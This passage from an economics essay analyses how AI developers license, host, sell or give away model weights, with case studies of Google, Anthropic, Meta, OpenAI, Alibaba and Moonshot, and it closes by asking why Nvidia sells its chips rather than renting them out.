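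Firms licensed more as the number of other firms that could supply the technology rose to about six, and less beyond that. A firm with five such competitors licensed about 50% more than a firm with none, other things being equal. A firm with 10% of a regional market licensed about 40% less than one with 5%. Firms also licensed less when different processes yielded noticeably different products. These results all fit the theory, including the decline with many suppliers.

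BP had a large share of the market for acetic acid and licensed that technology selectively, usually to reach markets it couldn't enter otherwise. In polyethylene, where BP's share was small and many others sold the technology, it licensed aggressively. The engineering firm Scientific Design had no stake in the market for ethylene glycol, an ingredient of antifreeze, and licensed its process to almost anyone. Fosfuri thinks this pushed Shell and Union Carbide to license more than they would have liked.

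Fosfuri had no direct measure of how different the products in his study were, so he combined three indirect ones, such as the number of raw materials from which firms could make each product. Firms trying to make their process the industry standard might also license more when they have more competitors, which would produce part of the same pattern. He chose mature products to reduce this problem, but this explanation would be harder to rule out in AI, where developers want programmers to build on their models. Chemical licences are also easier to police than licences for model weights. The plants in the study cost about $74 million on average, and an unlicensed plant is harder to hide than a copied file.

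Licensing an important technology may seriously harm the licensor later. *I never promised you a rose garden* finds that companies that licensed valuable technologies had slower growth in market share, and that they asked for stronger payment terms to compensate. Licensing may have caused the slower growth, but companies that already expected to fall behind may have been more willing to license.

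### Fixed fees and royalties

The main alternative to a fixed fee is a royalty, which the licensee pays per unit sold or as a percentage of its sales. According to *Two-part tariff licensing mechanisms*, most patent licences include a royalty.

A royalty on each unit raises the licensee's costs, so it sells less and the price stays higher. *Fee versus royalty licensing in a Cournot duopoly model* (Wang, 1998) shows that a patent holder competing with its licensee can therefore earn more from a royalty than from a fixed fee. In the example above, the sole supplier lost 178 by licensing for a fixed fee. If it charges a royalty of 20 per unit and takes the licensee's remaining profit as an upfront fee, it loses only 44. It still shouldn't license an identical competitor, but licensing a company that could reach some new customers might now be profitable.

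The result changes in the market with two suppliers, where adding a royalty of 10 reduces the licensor's total from 800 to 788. The other supplier's profit rises from 400 to 506, because it benefits from the higher price and pays no royalty. Fosfuri and Roca (2004) point out in *Optimal Licensing Strategy* that the usual case for royalties depends on the licensor being able to license every competitor. No AI developer can do this.

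A more practical advantage of royalties for AI is that neither side has to guess how much the customer will use the model. A charge per million tokens also reassures buyers who doubt the model's quality, as monthly payments for API access do.

However, charging by the token requires a reliable count. With API access, the supplier counts tokens on its own machines. If the customer runs the model, the only full record is on the customer's machines, and a dishonest customer could change it. The developer therefore needs a meter inside the customer's system that the customer can't alter. Google charges for its disconnected on-premises cloud according to the services and capacity a customer uses, and its software calculates the bill at the customer's site. A developer with enough control over the software to do this is close to selling a service.

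### Licensing to discourage research

Even a sole supplier may want to license if a competitor could develop the technology independently. Gallini (1984), in *Deterrence by market sharing*, argued that a firm may license a rival to make the rival's own research less attractive.

Suppose the rival in the example could develop an equivalent model for 500. It would do so, because it would then earn 711, a net gain of 211. The sole supplier therefore can't keep its 1,600. If it refuses to license, it earns 711, but if it sells a licence for just under 500, it earns almost 1,211 and the rival saves a little money. If development cost more than 711, the rival wouldn't develop the model, and the supplier should refuse to license, as before.

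The real benefit could be larger, since the rival's research might have produced something better. But there is little sign that access to other developers' models has discouraged the largest technology companies from doing their own research. Amazon, Google and Microsoft all sell Anthropic's models and still train their own.

### Closed models on the customer's premises

In August 2025, Google made its closed Gemini models generally available on Google Distributed Cloud, which runs Google's cloud software at the customer's site (SiliconANGLE, *Gemini AI lands on Google Distributed Cloud for secure on-premises adoption*, 2025). Early users include three Singaporean government agencies and the Japanese telecoms company KDDI (SC Media, *Google brings Gemini AI to on-premises data centers*).

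*New innovations in Google Distributed Cloud* (Sambi, 2026) describes the two versions that Google sells. The air-gapped version has no connection to outside networks and runs on hardware that Google supplies. With the connected version, customers use their own hardware while Google manages the software. According to Google's *Overview of Gemini on GDC connected API*, this software runs only on hardware configurations that Google has certified, and it keeps the model inside a protected virtual machine.

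Under the definitions used here, the air-gapped version is API access, although it resembles a licence for the weights because the model sits in the customer's building with no link to Google. Google says in its terms of service that the generative models are "not licensed to Customer". The customer gets a licence for some of the surrounding software, but the models come only as part of an installation that Google operates. The customer can send requests through an API but may not download any part of a model. The AWS AI Factories that offer models from Anthropic and OpenAI also count as API access.

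Google's other terms address most of the dangers of licensing. Customers may not use the service or its output to develop a competing product, or use the output to create or improve a similar model. These terms limit rent dissipation and distillation. Google can suspend service if it suspects a breach, although it may have trouble finding evidence at a site with no outside connection.

The customer must also protect the models by allowing access only to staff who need it for deployment or maintenance, keeping access logs, limiting the use of external storage devices, securing the rooms and escorting visitors. It must report any security breach promptly, and Google can end the customer's use of the models if it neglects these duties. When the contract ends, the customer must delete the models from every system it can access.

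The health ministry from the earlier example would have a more basic problem, because Google's terms prohibit clinical use of its generative AI services, though they allow scheduling and other administrative work. A system that answers clinicians' questions about patients would probably break those terms, even if the ministry kept every record in its own building.

These offers have spread much as the theory predicts. Google offered a leading closed model on customers' premises in 2025, and AWS later announced that it would offer Anthropic's and OpenAI's models in a similar form. A developer that refused would have risked losing the most security-conscious customers to one that agreed. But better technology for protecting installed models and governments' interest in digital sovereignty could also explain the timing. In any case, these developers are competing to install a service and still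 avoid licensing the weights to the customer.

### Is hosting by a cloud partner licensing?

Amazon sells access to Anthropic's models through Bedrock, an AWS service that offers models from several developers. According to AWS's *Does Amazon Bedrock share input and output data with model providers*, AWS deploys each developer's models on its own cloud, in a dedicated account that the developer can't access. So AWS holds a working copy of the weights and runs it without the developer's involvement.

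Offering a model through a cloud company such as AWS counts as licensing if what matters is who holds the weights, because a named company has a copy under a contract that limits its use. The developer can also attach conditions. AWS's *Data retention* says that some developers make their models available only if Amazon has people review customers' prompts and the models' answers. AWS does the reviewing and doesn't share the content with the developer.

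Anthropic's cloud revenue looks more like resale than licensing. Futurum Group's *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch* explains that Anthropic counts everything customers pay for its models through AWS, Microsoft Azure and Google Cloud as its own revenue, then records the cloud companies' share as an expense. A licensor would normally count only the royalty. In its accounts, Anthropic therefore appears as the seller to the final customer, and the cloud company takes a commission.

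In economic terms, the arrangement is mostly distribution. When a customer switches from Anthropic's own API to Bedrock, Anthropic loses the cloud's commission but keeps the rest of the sale. Rent dissipation is much smaller than if Amazon could pay once and sell the model at any price. The deal seems best described as a hosting licence combined with a resale agreement. The cloud's customers have only API access in either case.

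Microsoft's agreement with OpenAI is closer to the licences in Arora and Fosfuri's theory. In October 2025, the companies announced that Microsoft would have rights to OpenAI's models and products until 2032. Microsoft uses OpenAI's models in its Copilot products, which compete with ChatGPT for business customers. But Microsoft also owned about 27% of OpenAI at the time, so it would bear some of the cost if it took too many of OpenAI's customers.

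### Why ordinary customers rarely get frontier weights

Leakage matters more than rent dissipation here. If a leak would cost the developer 600, as in the earlier example, a licence sold to a small customer for 10 is worthwhile only if the chance of a leak is below 1.7%. For a licence to a cloud company whose sales bring in 300, the limit is 50%. The cloud company can also serve thousands of customers from machines it guards itself, so the developer doesn't have to trust each customer with a copy.

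A cloud company already measures its customers' use, so a licensor can easily charge it a share of sales. But the cloud company also has its own chips, data centres and customers, which makes it the sort of competitor Teece warned about.

Developers may accept this because both sides have a lot to lose. Fortune (2026) reports that Amazon's stake in Anthropic was worth $74.2 billion on paper early in the year, and that Anthropic had committed to spend more than $100 billion on Amazon's chips and cloud over a decade. *Anthropic's IPO filing shows $16.3bn of revenue* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Anthropic owed Amazon, Google and Microsoft a combined total of at least $269 billion for computing. A cloud company that misused the weights would endanger an important customer and, in Amazon's case, a valuable investment. These commitments also make it harder for Anthropic to leave a partner that treats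 it badly.

Governments are attractive customers because they can pay for a dedicated installation, many already guard secrets, and they have little interest in reselling a model. But a foreign government is hard to sue, which gives a supplier good reason to keep operating the system itself.

Better control over installed models may eventually let developers work with a wider group of partners. StorageNewsletter's *Cirrascale Expands Model Offerings to Include Gemini on Google Distributed Cloud* reports that Cirrascale, a much smaller cloud company, now offers Gemini on premises too. If Google can keep the weights out of its partner's reach, it has less need for partners with as much to lose as Amazon.

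Some developers sell ordinary businesses a licence to run a model themselves, but usually for models whose weights the developers have already published. In July 2024, the French developer Mistral released the weights of Mistral Large 2 for research and required companies to buy a licence to run it commercially on their own machines. The same month, Stability AI, which makes image generators, let companies with annual revenue under $1 million use its models commercially for free and required larger ones to pay.

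These developers had many competitors and a small share of the market, so under the theory they should license more than the leaders. Selling one more licence adds almost no risk of a leak, because anyone can already download the weights. But the developer can't easily tell who is using them commercially. A large bank may pay for technical support and to avoid a lawsuit, while a small company abroad can use the weights without paying and will probably never hear from the developer.

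## Giving weights away

Unlike Mistral and Stability AI, many developers that publish their weights charge businesses nothing. Anyone can download OpenAI's gpt-oss or many of Alibaba's Qwen models and build a business on them without paying either company. As a licensing deal, this looks like the worst available, because the weights are certain to spread, the fee is zero and every recipient is a possible competitor. A profit-seeking developer that does it must therefore expect to earn money some other way.

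### What a developer gets for a free model

The usual explanation for giving weights away is that the company sells a complement, a product that customers buy more of when models get cheaper or better. Suppose a hospital would pay 100 in total for a working system that summarises records. If the model costs 40, the hospital will spend at most 60 on computing. If the model is free, it might spend the full 100. A company that sells computing therefore benefits from free models if the hospital buys the computing from it, so Alibaba gains from a free Qwen model mainly when the hospital runs it on Alibaba Cloud. Nvidia is better placed because most companies that host models buy its chips.

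*Open Sourcing GPTs* (Habibi, 2025) reviews earlier research on why companies publish software they could have sold. The motive that comes up most is to increase demand for complementary products. Companies also publish so that outsiders will find faults and contribute improvements, in the hope that their design becomes the standard, or to show off their engineers. Habibi compares this to the ironmakers of nineteenth-century Cleveland, in the north of England, who freely shared improvements to their blast furnaces. Those were mostly small firms that did little research of their own, whereas the companies publishing AI models include some of the largest in the world.

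A free model also limits what rivals can charge. If a closed model is worth $30 more to a customer than the best free one, its developer can't charge that customer more than $30 above the cost of running the free one. A company that doesn't sell models can limit a competitor's prices this way at almost no cost.

Setting a standard can also help competitors. Xu and colleagues point out that DeepSeek built DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B on Alibaba's Qwen2.5-32B, and that the same fine-tuning software works with both. A company that has adapted its product to Qwen can therefore reuse much of that work if it switches to DeepSeek.

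Finally, some customers, such as a health ministry that can't send patient records abroad, will never use the developer's API. The developer loses no API fees when they run the free model themselves.

Some developers gain much more from these benefits than others. A developer that depends on API sales and has no cloud, chip or social network business gains little from most of them.

### How large a lead is worth keeping

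Suppose a model earns its owner 10 in API revenue for each point by which it beats the best free alternative, and publishing it would bring in 50 of extra profit from complements. The owner breaks even at a lead of 5 points. With a lead of 3, the API earns only 30, so the owner should publish the model, but with a lead of 8 it earns 80, so the owner should keep the model closed.

In deciding whether to publish a model's weights, a developer should consider the model's lead over the best free one rather than its absolute quality. If a competitor publishes a model that is 6 points better than the previous best free one, a lead of 8 points shrinks to 2, and a developer that was right to stay closed may now be right to publish. One release can set off others this way, although the extra profit from complements might also shrink once customers have a good free model.

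Habibi tested the idea on 86 language models from a Stanford database. All had real or estimated scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge marked out of 100. For each model, Habibi measured the lead over the best open model available at the time. An extra 10 points of lead was associated with a 10 to 11 percentage point lower chance that the developer published the weights. After accounting for the lead, Habibi found that the score itself made practically no difference to that chance, as expected from the break-even.

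For-profit developers were 14 to 18 percentage points less likely to publish than other organisations. But Google, Meta and Microsoft were about 21 points more likely to publish than other for-profit developers with a similar lead. The two effects roughly cancel, so the three companies were about as likely to publish as a university or a non-profit.

An obvious weakness of the data is that they mostly compare different developers instead of following one developer as its lead grows or shrinks. OpenAI and Anthropic made many of the best models and kept nearly all of them closed, partly for safety reasons, and that alone would produce much of the pattern. The result for large technology companies also depends on just three firms.

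### Who owns the applications

To explain why large technology companies publish more, Habibi models a firm that owns some share of all the applications that could use AI. In each period, the firm can publish its AI model permanently or keep it closed for now and sell access to everyone else.

If a firm publishes its model's weights, everyone who uses the model helps improve it. In Habibi's notation, quality rises from q to q + ψK + φX in the next period, where K and X are the computing that the firm and outsiders, respectively, put into using the model, and ψ and φ measure how much improvement each produces. If the firm keeps the model closed, quality rises only to q + ψK. The firm collects API fees, but customers who find the API too expensive use and improve the best free model instead.

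Three results follow. First, as in the simple break-even, the firm publishes below a certain threshold and stays closed above it. Second, a firm that expects to remain closed should charge less than the price that would maximise its revenue today, because every customer it drives away strengthens the free alternative. Third, a firm with a small lead gains if the open community becomes more productive, while a firm with a large lead would gain if something, such as regulation, made that community less productive. Habibi notes that some large technology companies were calling for rules on open releases at the time, though they may also have believed what they said about the dangers.

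The most distinctive prediction is that publishing weights is most attractive to a firm that owns an intermediate share of the applications. A firm with few applications gets little from outsiders' improvements, so it prefers API fees. A firm that owned nearly all of them would also get little, because hardly any outsiders would be left to contribute.

In a crude model, the firm has a share s of applications. Outsiders contribute in proportion to their share, 1 − s, and the firm benefits from their contributions in proportion to s. Suppose the profit from publishing the weights is 200 × s × (1 − s), and each point of lead still earns 10 through the API.

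| Firm's share of applications | Profit from publishing | Publishes if its lead is below |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 4 | 0.4 points |
| 10% | 18 | 1.8 points |
| 20% | 32 | 3.2 points |
| 50% | 50 | 5 points |
| 80% | 32 | 3.2 points |
| 95% | 9.5 | About 1 point |

The bottom half of the table is less certain than the top. A firm that owns 95% of the applications also has very few outsiders to sell API access to, so it gives up less by publishing. If API revenue shrank in exact proportion, the threshold would keep rising with size. In Habibi's full model, both the gain from publishing and the lost API revenue shrink, and the inverted U comes from solving the model numerically with parameter values that Habibi says not to take literally.

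This may not matter much in practice, because no company is near the bottom half. As a rough measure of reach, Habibi counted the technical categories that appear in patent applications involving language generation. Meta's patent applications covered 11% of these categories, Microsoft's 12%, Google's 13% and IBM's 25%, the widest coverage. Under the theory, companies like these should publish more as they own more applications.

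All of this assumes that outsiders improve a published model and that their improvements get back to the firm. Habibi tested the first assumption using Meta's LLaMA, which Meta gave to researchers on 24 February 2023 under a licence that barred commercial use. Somebody posted the weights publicly about a week later. Habibi compared the activity of about 6,400 language-model researchers on GitHub, a code-sharing site, with that of about 4,800 people who worked on popular projects outside AI. The researchers' activity dipped in the first week, perhaps while they tried out the new model, then rose. The estimated increase ranged from 40% to 140%, depending on the method and the period.

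That range is very wide, and the field was unusually busy in early 2023. The researchers' activity was already rising slightly before the release, and Habibi had no data on who used LLaMA. The increase was smaller but still present when Habibi looked only at the weeks before OpenAI released GPT-4 in mid-March. The clear rise in publicly visible code came from academics, with no clear change among researchers in industry. The academics' code is useful to Meta, which can read it. But a bank that fine-tunes the model on its own records will probably keep the result private, so Meta gets less back than the amount of use would suggest.

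### Choosing the fee and the openness together

The firm Habibi describes either publishes its model's weights or sells access. Alibaba does both with the same model, a combination that Xu and colleagues study in a paper revised in November 2026. They treat openness as a matter of degree and include anything that makes a model easier to adapt, such as weights, documentation, tools and licence terms, so even a closed API can be partly open.

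The economic model has two periods and three companies. An incumbent developer sets a high or low fee and a level of openness. A second company, the deployer, adapts the incumbent's AI model for its own product, such as a coding assistant. In the second period, a new developer offers a competing AI model at the low fee, and the deployer decides whether to switch.

Openness helps the incumbent at first, because a model that is easier to adapt gets more use and earns more fees. But some of what the incumbent publishes also makes the newcomer's model easier to adapt, as with Qwen and DeepSeek. Meanwhile, the deployer learns the quirks of the incumbent's model by using it, and this experience doesn't help with other models. The deployer stays with the incumbent if kQ ≥ η, where η is the incumbent's openness in the first period, Q is how much the deployer adapts and uses the model in that period,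 and k is how much the deployer learns per unit of use.

The incumbent then has three strategies worth considering. With **Harvest**, it charges the high fee, opens up fully and accepts that the deployer will leave. With **Defend**, it keeps the high fee but restricts openness enough to stop the deployer from leaving. With **Dominate**, it cuts the fee, which encourages so much use and learning that the incumbent can be fairly open and still keep the deployer.

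The table applies the formulas to values from one of Xu and colleagues' illustrations. The deployer earns 5 per unit of use, the fee is 2.5 or 0.5, and openness can go up to 1.5.

| Learning (k) | Best strategy | First fee | Openness | First-period use | Who supplies the second period | Incumbent's total revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | Harvest | 2.5 | 1.50 | 3.1 | Newcomer | 7.8 |
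| 0.20 | Defend | 2.5 | 0.33 | 1.7 | Incumbent | 7.9 |
| 0.26 | Dominate | 0.5 | 1.41 | 5.4 | Incumbent | 9.5 |

Openness falls and then rises as learning gets stronger. So a very open developer may have given up on keeping its customers, or it may be confident enough of keeping them to be generous. An observer can use the fee to tell which is the case.

A government rule requiring full openness would nearly triple total welfare in the middle row, from about 56 to 154. The paper defines total welfare as the profits of all three companies plus the benefit to users. In the bottom row the same rule lowers welfare from about 159 to 154, which Xu and colleagues call the openness trap. The incumbent can no longer keep the deployer, so it has no reason to charge a low fee and raises it from 0.5 to 2.5. First-period use drops from 5.4 to 3.1 even though the model is slightly more open, and a small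 rise in second-period use doesn't make up for the loss.

With these numbers, the loss from the trap is about 3%, and the trap occurs only when k is between roughly 0.257 and 0.267, at the top of the range the model allows. Other numbers could make the trap larger. But it can also disappear if some of the deployer's experience carries over to other models, as it probably would for a company that mostly writes prompts and tests. The paper is better read as a warning that developers will change their prices in response to an openness rule than as a case against such rules.

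Xu and colleagues' model also leaves out much that matters for exports. It assumes that the deployer can't run the weights itself or pay another company to host them, which is a strange restriction because that freedom is most of the appeal of open weights. When Meta published Muse Spark Open in October 2026, seven other platforms offered paid access to it on the same day. With that many sellers, the developer can't charge a high fee for hosting a fully open model, and Harvest looks much less profitable. Xu and colleagues also hold the quality of the AI models fixed and ignore the developer's other revenue, so their analysis doesn't cover a company that publishes weights to help its advertising or cloud business.

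The welfare totals also leave out security harms. A criminal who fine-tunes a published model to write malware adds to "use" like anyone else, and the totals don't subtract the harm to victims.

The model also has no borders, and adding them changes who would want the openness rule. Suppose the incumbent developer is American, and the deployer, its users and the newcomer are all abroad. In the middle row, the rule raises the foreigners' total from about 48 to 146 and lowers the American developer's revenue from 7.9 to 7.8. So an importing country has a strong economic reason to ask for openness, and the exporting country has little economic reason to refuse.

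### Meta's two models in one week

Meta published its Llama models through 2025 and earned little from them directly. Mark Zuckerberg, its chief executive, said in 2023 that he didn't expect much revenue from Llama in the near term and wanted to build the technology into all of Meta's products. This closely resembles Habibi's account of a firm with many applications.

In April 2026 Meta launched a new model, Muse Spark, but did not release the weights. Fortune (2026) called it even more proprietary than rivals' paid models, because it ran Meta's own assistant and only selected partners could reach it through an API. Meta said it hoped to open later versions. In August it published Glimmer, a much smaller model derived from Muse Spark. In September it released Muse Spark 1.3 and wouldn't say whether it would open the weights, according to *Meta's new AI model edges closer to OpenAI and Anthropic*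 (Constantin, 2026).

On 12 October Meta launched Muse Wonder, which it called its most capable model yet, according to AsiaOne's *Meta releases Muse Wonder AI models to challenge Anthropic and OpenAI* (2026). Three days later it published the weights of Muse Spark Open, a less advanced model. According to Kitson's *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open* (2026), Meta wants to keep Muse Wonder proprietary, and Meta's Alexandr Wang said the company generally doesn't open its most advanced technology, for reasons of security and performance.

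The October releases appear to fit the break-even rule, with the model furthest ahead kept closed and the weaker one given away. The change in April is harder to explain. Meta owned much the same applications as it had a year earlier, so its size can't account for the change. Muse Spark wasn't obviously a leader either. According to Fortune, version 1.1 still trailed Anthropic's and OpenAI's flagship models on one coding benchmark in July, although Habibi's rule concerns the lead over open models.

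The Next Web (2026) suggested that Meta closed the model to protect its technical innovations while it tried to catch up. Habibi's model can't account for that motive because it leaves out the race between developers, a gap Habibi acknowledges. A simpler explanation is that Meta has started to sell API access. When Meta earned nothing from an API, a lead had no value to it, so it could publish everything. Once a larger lead brings in more revenue, the model produces a threshold for publishing weights.

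Lambert (2026), in *Meta shakes up the frontiers, open and closed*, calls Muse Spark Open the strongest American open model by some margin, but says it is still behind the best Chinese ones. In Habibi's model, a firm gains nothing by publishing a model worse than the best free one, because nobody would switch to it. Meta evidently expects some people to switch. Some American customers can't or won't use a Chinese model, and until recently the best free alternative for them was much worse. Kitson reports that Wang wants the centre of open AI development to stay in the United States and expects developers in China to use Meta's model too. There may be two or three partly separate markets for free models, each with its own leader.

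Giving weights away also serves customers who don't trust anyone's API. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) describes running the whole 816-billion-parameter model on two Apple desktop computers (parameters are the numbers that make up the weights). The licence has "limited commercial terms" that let many developers use the model for free, which implies that Meta may still charge some of the others.

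Kitson also links the release to the EU's AI Act, which exempts open-source models from some documentation duties if they don't pose a systemic risk. This seems a better explanation for Glimmer, which has 30 billion parameters and the permissive Apache 2.0 licence, than for Muse Spark Open. A model as large as Muse Spark Open may well count as a systemic risk, and a licence with commercial restrictions may not count as open source.

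### OpenAI and Alibaba keep the best for themselves

OpenAI published two gpt-oss models under Apache 2.0 on 5 August 2025. Two days later it released GPT-5, which it kept closed. Here too, it gave away something close to what was already free and charged for the rest. OpenAI doesn't have Meta's range of applications, so it probably profited little from publishing the models, but it probably lost little too. A bank that runs gpt-oss on its own machines because it can't send data to OpenAI was never going to use the API for that work, and it might buy GPT-5 for something less sensitive. Habibi found Google doing much the same, publishing small models and keeping its larger ones closed.

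Alibaba has more to gain from complements, because its Qwen models bring customers to Alibaba Cloud. Other developers have also built on the models. Xu and colleagues cite a count by Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, of more than 150,000 Qwen derivatives published by August 2026.

Even so, Alibaba doesn't release the weights of all its models. In November 2026 it launched Qwen4-Max, which it claimed rivalled the models of Anthropic and OpenAI, and kept the weights private, as Bloomberg reported in *Alibaba Unveils New Flagship AI Model in Riposte to US Rivals*. Alibaba had also kept Qwen2.5-Max and Qwen3-Max closed, so its policy has been fairly stable, though some commentary treats such decisions as a retreat from openness. The policy looks a lot like Google's.

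Alibaba offers cheap access and useful public tools, and a large group of developers know its models well. This is consistent with Alibaba being what Xu and colleagues call a Dominate firm, but they warn against drawing that conclusion from such evidence, since good marketing or a better model could produce the same picture. A proper test would need to measure how much less work an experienced Qwen team has to do on its next Qwen project than on its next DeepSeek project.

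### How far behind are open models?

The best open models were roughly one generation behind the best closed ones in mid-2026. In July the testing firm Artificial Analysis ranked Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 third on its index of overall ability and judged it comparable to Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. By then Anthropic and OpenAI had stronger flagship models in Fable 5, Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6.

Chinese developers are well ahead in open models. Lambert estimates that without two American releases in October, Meta's Muse Spark Open and Reflection's Beam, more than 20 Chinese open models would have been better than the best Western one. Those releases roughly halved the gap between the best American and Chinese open models. Meta's model is still behind Chinese models released in July and August, so the American lag is at least two months. If anything, China's lead has grown since then. Moonshot published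 the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November, and Sebastian Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026) reports that it led all open models on another Artificial Analysis index in early December.

A one-generation lag between open and closed models doesn't matter to a hospital that wants discharge letters drafted, but it matters a great deal to a company selling a coding agent. Needs like the hospital's stay roughly the same while open models improve, so the free model becomes good enough for more and more customers. This reduces what a closed developer can charge them, even if its lead over open models never shrinks.

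The number of people abroad who use these models is much harder to estimate. The 150,000 Qwen derivatives are strong evidence of interest from programmers, but Hugging Face counted published models, and one enthusiast can publish dozens. A ministry that downloads Qwen once and serves it to 50,000 staff adds one to the download count and nothing to the count of derivatives. Companies that host open models know how much their customers use them, but no one sees the use on private servers. The figures therefore don't clearly show whether open weights are a small or a large part of a country's AI use.

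### Why do Chinese developers publish so much?

Moonshot is hard to explain with Habibi's theory. It published the weights of K3, and then those of K3.1 Pro twelve days after that model's launch, having removed material on cyberattacks from the training data. Under the theory, Moonshot should want API fees, because it is a young company with no large cloud business or social network. It has also had the best open model in the world, which should give it even more reason to keep its models closed.

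There are at least four explanations, and two of them shift the break-even by making a lead worth less. First, American export controls have made advanced chips scarce in China, so serving foreign customers is expensive. If the developer publishes the weights, those customers can run the model on their own chips. Second, many foreign customers distrust an API run from China, where the National Intelligence Law applies. If scarce chips and distrust cut the revenue from each point of lead from 10 to 2, the break-even rises from 5 points to 25, and the developer should publish whenever its lead is smaller than that.

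The Chinese government's "AI Plus" plan of August 2025 supports open-source AI, so a developer that publishes its weights might expect official goodwill, or at least less trouble. Chinese developers also have less API revenue to protect, because they are behind the best American ones, and a customer who wants the strongest closed model will buy it from Anthropic or OpenAI.

State encouragement alone can't be the main reason companies release weights, because Alibaba faces the same government and kept Qwen4-Max closed. The idea that companies release weights when their models are behind fits Alibaba better, since it held back the model it said had caught up. But Alibaba has kept its flagships closed for years, including when they were further behind. Throughout that time, it has had a big cloud business with customers in China, who aren't put off by a Chinese API.

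Moonshot depends more on attention from abroad, and I think distrust is a large part of why it publishes, along with the shortage of chips. An American start-up that would never send its code to Beijing can rent K3 from an American host. Moonshot may not earn anything from that, but it gains a reputation that helps it raise money and hire people, and some users will eventually pay for its own service. It was also the only seller during the twelve-day delay. Publishing doesn't remove all distrust. By October 2026, US federal agencies could no longer use DeepSeek.

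The explanations lead to different predictions. If Moonshot publishes weights because it lacks chips, it should publish less once it has plenty of them. If it publishes because it is behind, it should stop when it catches up, regardless of its chip supply. If a Moonshot model matched the best American ones and still appeared on Hugging Face two weeks later, that would be strong evidence against the second explanation. It would suggest that foreign customers' distrust, or pressure from Beijing, matters more than how far behind Moonshot is.

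## Selling chips and renting them out

A developer that is short of chips, as Moonshot seems to be, can buy more or rent them from a company that already has them. A chipmaker can likewise sell its chips or rent them out. Economists have a well-known argument that a supplier without competitors should prefer to rent, but Nvidia, which supplies most of the world's AI chips, mostly sells them.

### Why a monopolist would rather rent

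In "Durability and Monopoly" (1972), Ronald Coase imagined that one person owned all the land in the United States. After selling some of it at a high price, the owner would gain by selling a little more at a lower price to people who had refused the first offer. Buyers who expect this will wait. Coase concluded that the price might fall to the competitive level "in the twinkling of an eye". The owner could avoid this by leasing the land or by promising to buy it back at the original price. A manufacturer could also make its product less durable.

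Jeremy Bulow worked through a two-period version in "Durable-Goods Monopolists" (1982). Suppose chips last for two periods and cost nothing to make, and a payment in the second period is worth as much as one in the first. The price of using a chip for one period is P = 100 − Q, where Q is the number of chips in use that period.

A supplier that rents earns the most by renting out 50 chips at a price of 50 per period. This brings in 2,500 in each of the two periods, or 5,000 in total.

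A supplier that sells could match this by selling 50 chips at 100 each, or 50 per period of use, and never selling another. But once it has sold them, it can earn another 625 by selling 25 more at 25 each. Buyers anticipate this and expect a chip's use to be worth only 25 in the second period, so they pay 75 for each of the first 50 chips instead of 100. The supplier then earns 4,375 in total.

The supplier can do slightly better by selling fewer chips at first. If it sells q chips in the first period, it does best in the second by selling (100 − q)/2 more at a price of (100 − q)/2. First-period buyers therefore pay 1.5 × (100 − q) each, and the supplier earns 1.5q(100 − q) + (100 − q)²/4 in total. This is highest when q is 40. The supplier then sells 40 chips at 90 in the first period and 30 at 30 in the second, and earns 4,500.

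Renting earns 500 more because the supplier still owns the chips in the second period, so if it cuts the price then, it loses income on every chip in use. If the supplier has sold its chips, the earlier buyers bear that loss instead. They expect it, so they pay less in the first place.

### Why Nvidia mostly sells

The simplest explanation is that AI chips become outdated quickly. Since 2024, Nvidia has aimed to release a new generation of data-centre chips every year. If a chip bought in the first period does half as much work as a new one in the second period, selling earns 4,853, so the loss from selling falls from 500 to 147. If the old chip is worthless by then, selling and renting earn the same. But large cloud companies usually spread the cost of their servers over five or six years in their accounts, which suggests that old chips keep earning for longer than Nvidia's release schedule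 implies.

Scarcity works in a similar way. Nvidia relies on other companies, chiefly TSMC in Taiwan, to manufacture its chips. A supplier that can get only 25 chips in each period can't sell many more later, so buyers don't need to fear a price cut. It earns 4,375 whether it sells or rents. The shortage works as a commitment only while buyers expect it to last.

Obsolescence and scarcity explain why Nvidia gives up little by selling chips instead of renting them out, but at best they make it indifferent between the two.

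Renting ties up capital, since the supplier must pay for the chips now and collect the rent over several years. In the example, suppose customers value second-period money in full but the supplier values each dollar of it at only 70 cents. Renting and selling are then worth almost the same, about 4,250. If each period lasts two years, selling becomes the better choice only when the supplier could earn almost 20% a year by investing its money elsewhere. Nvidia can raise money more cheaply than that, and it could probably borrow on better terms than many of the small cloud companies that buy its chips. The capital explanation is more convincing for the other things that renting requires. Nvidia would need land, power, cooling, staff and a sales force, which Amazon, Google and Microsoft already have.

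Those companies are also among Nvidia's largest customers, and all design their own AI chips. If Nvidia competed with them for cloud business, they would have more reason to use their own chips. When Nvidia launched a rental service, DGX Cloud, in 2023, it placed the machines with cloud companies such as Oracle and Microsoft instead of setting up as their rival.

Competition from other chips can reverse Coase's result. Suppose a rival with an equally good chip arrives in the second period, and the two suppliers then compete as in the licensing example. A supplier that rents has to share the whole second-period market and earns 3,611 in total. One that sells has already met part of the demand before the rival arrives, and it earns 3,636. Selling earns the supplier only 25 more, but it cuts the rival's earnings from 1,111 to 331. If entering the market costs the rival 500, it will enter if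 the first supplier rents. The first supplier can keep it out by selling 40 chips in the first period, and then earns the full 4,500.

| Situation | Renting earns | Selling earns |
|---|---|---|
| Two periods, one supplier | 5,000 | 4,500 |
| Old chips do half the work of new ones in the second period | 5,000 | 4,853 |
| Old chips are worthless in the second period | 5,000 | 5,000 |
| The supplier can get only 25 chips per period | 4,375 | 4,375 |
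| A rival arrives in the second period | 3,611 | 3,636 |
| A rival arrives only if it can earn at least 500 | 3,611 | 4,500 |

Antitrust law is a weaker explanation. The United Shoe Machinery Corporation leased its most important machines and refused to sell them, and in 1953 a federal court ordered it to offer them for sale as well. IBM accepted a similar duty for its computers in a 1956 settlement. Those orders don't bind Nvidia, but with its market share, it would risk a similar case if it refused to sell. The law therefore gives Nvidia a reason to offer chips for sale, but it could also rent them out.

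The most convincing reasons for Nvidia to sell chips rather than rent them out are that cloud companies are better placed to run data centres and that Nvidia doesn't want to lose their orders to competing chips. Both reasons matter at least as much abroad, where Nvidia would have to negotiate for land and power in dozens of countries, and where some governments are paying for chips of their own.

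### What the seller gives up

Suppose a Malaysian company buys 1,000 Nvidia chips and rents them to a Chinese developer. Nvidia, the Malaysian company and the developer then have different powers over the chips.

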